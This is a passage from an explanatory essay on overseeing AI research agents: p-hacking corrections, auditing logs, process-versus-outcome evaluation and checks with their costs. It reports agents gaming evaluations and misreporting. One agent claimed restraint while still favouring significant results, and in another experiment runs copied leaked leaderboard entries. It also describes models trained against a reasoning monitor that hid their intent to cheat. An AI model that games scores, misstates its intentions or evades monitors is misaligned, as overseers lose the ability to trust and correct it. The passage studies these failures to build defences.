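Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on an agent's ability to start over with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun the agent on many random parts of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis. Suppose that when this analysis gives a result that looks at least as favorable as the original, the agent picks it twice as often as it does overall. By Bayes' rule, the reported p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect) should then double, for example from 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5 percent.

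The method doesn't rely on what the agent says about itself. In one application, an agent said it was trying to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An overseer who read only the agent's stated intentions would have missed this.

Researchers usually guard against selective reporting by preregistering, which is publishing their analysis plan before they collect the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this doesn't work when the data come from a language model that is already available, because a researcher can run the analysis privately, see the result and then register the plan. It proposes registering the plan for a model that doesn't exist yet.

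Agents don't always report selectively. Luo and colleagues also gave their two systems a choice between two equally valid measures of accuracy, and found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only the more favorable one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the prompt listed first. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied reported negative results as findings in their papers.

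### Auditing papers and logs

A finished paper contains little evidence of these problems. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor check papers by the two systems for four kinds of flaws. For each kind, half of the papers had the flaw. The auditor was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Even with the logs, the auditor would raise many false alarms. It caught 78 percent of the flawed projects but also flagged 30 percent of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, it would flag 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so only 22 percent of its alarms would be correct. It could still help a person decide which projects to read first. The auditor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current model would probably do better.

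Peer review is not a reliable check. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that reviewers accept. Reviewers' decisions are also quite random. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

### Judging the result or the process

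In an essay from the series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and the process that produced it, such as an AI and its training. Most evaluation combines the two. We trust a colleague's report partly because we can check it and partly because we know the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith argues that evidence about the process becomes more important as outputs become harder to check.

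How hard research is to oversee depends on the field. Some work aims only to raise a numerical score. Ordinary science also requires people to interpret experiments, but later experiments can correct their interpretations. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or overall strategies for AI safety, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a weak record of settling such questions.

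Ríos-García and colleagues take the strictest position, that judging outcomes can't detect bad reasoning and that a result from an agent that ignores evidence isn't justified even if it is correct. Their model of good practice is DENDRAL, a 1965 program that worked out molecular structures by generating candidates and eliminating those that didn't fit the data. People could inspect every rule it used. Ríos-García and colleagues want developers to train models on the quality of their reasoning, because changing the scaffold doesn't fix bad reasoning.

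This argument is convincing about agents but less so about results. An agent that succeeds by luck may well fail on the next problem, so one success is a poor reason to trust it. But if a program passes a well-designed test on new data, that is good evidence that it works on data of that kind, however the agent found it. DENDRAL itself worked by generating candidates and eliminating most of them, and it was easy to inspect because its rules were explicit.

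Wen and colleagues expect that people's main task will become designing evaluations, since agents can already propose and run experiments quickly. They still find it much faster to understand and verify the agents' ideas than to come up with their own. But if training rewards only outcomes, they expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify, so they suggest training agents to make their work understandable.

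This plan is demanding, as the researchers' own experience shows. They put substantial effort into an evaluation for a single problem, and the agents found flaws in it that none of the researchers had foreseen.

Training on written reasoning carries its own risk, whether the aim is to make the reasoning sounder or clearer. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. Models trained heavily with a reward for satisfying the monitor kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. A developer who wants to use an agent's reasoning as evidence therefore has a reason not to reward the agent for how that reasoning looks.

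*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on hard-to-check questions will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, even if no agent intends sabotage. This is a problem for both directed and undirected search. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors, and a larger volume of research will make those errors harder to spot. For example, if three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 30 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it less than 3 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss it 30 percent of the time.

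Carlsmith is more hopeful. He expects that people can automate empirical safety research first, because experiments can check it, and then use it to develop and test better ways of evaluating conceptual safety research. This could work if methods that succeed on questions with known answers also succeed on questions without them, which is hard to test.

### When a checker settles the matter

If a checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof, the proof is correct whether the system reasoned its way to it or tried a million arguments. In the formula for inflated scores, the noise is zero and the reliability is 1, so more attempts don't make the result less trustworthy. Carlsmith cites formal methods as one reason science has a good record of evaluating its own work.

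An overseer still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means and that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions. These are premises too, but a person can usually read them in far less time than the proof. Mathematicians who want to understand why the argument works, and forecasters who want to predict whether the system will solve the next problem, still need to know about the process, because Lean's check doesn't show either.

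Little AI research can be checked this way. It may be possible to state a mathematical bound or the correctness of a program exactly and formally, but not the claim that a training method makes models safer, because nobody can list in advance all the situations in which a model should behave well.

### Checks and their costs

| Mode | Check | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | Keep every attempt and its score | How much of the winner's lead is probably noise | Time to read the record |
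| Undirected | Rerun the finalists | Lucky scores | More runs |
| Undirected | Use a final test on new kinds of data | Overfitting and exploits | New data, which lose value with each use |
| Directed | Test the premise separately | Ideas that rest on a mistake | A small experiment for each premise |
| Directed | Rerun the agent with changed evidence | Whether the evidence influenced the idea | Dozens of agent runs |
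| Directed | Have experts read the argument | Weak steps and missing alternatives | Days of work per paper |

For undirected search, rerunning a few finalists is an efficient way to pick a better winner. In the example with 100 proposals, running every proposal four times raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the winner's expected true lead from 1.8 to 2.2, but takes 300 extra runs. Running only the ten best proposals three more times should give most of that improvement with 30 extra runs. The winner then needs one more measurement that wasn't used to choose it, or its reported score will still be too high.

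Developers should also keep the evaluator, the answers and other agents' results out of the agent's reach. In Smith's experiment, a temporary leak let two runs read the study's leaderboard and submit copies of an earlier winner. An audit caught this before the analysis, and Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period. Such barriers can prevent tampering and copying, but Anthropic's agents exploited the scores, which an agent has to see to improve. Catching that kind of exploitation probably requires a final test that differs from the one used during the search in more than its examples.

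The final test loses its value if people keep using it to choose programs. If 20 teams each submit a program and the organizers announce the one with the best final score, its score is inflated again, even if each team used the test only once.

Testing a premise is the cheapest check on directed search, and it can make the full experiment unnecessary. The test must be good enough for a sound premise to pass, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned approaches after small tests on artificial data. Rerunning the agent gives better evidence of whether it used the premise, because its stated reason may not have influenced the idea. Reruns are affordable for a short data analysis. For a research project with a $3,000 budget, 50 reruns could cost $150,000, so it would be better for an overseer to rerun only the step where the agent chose its idea.
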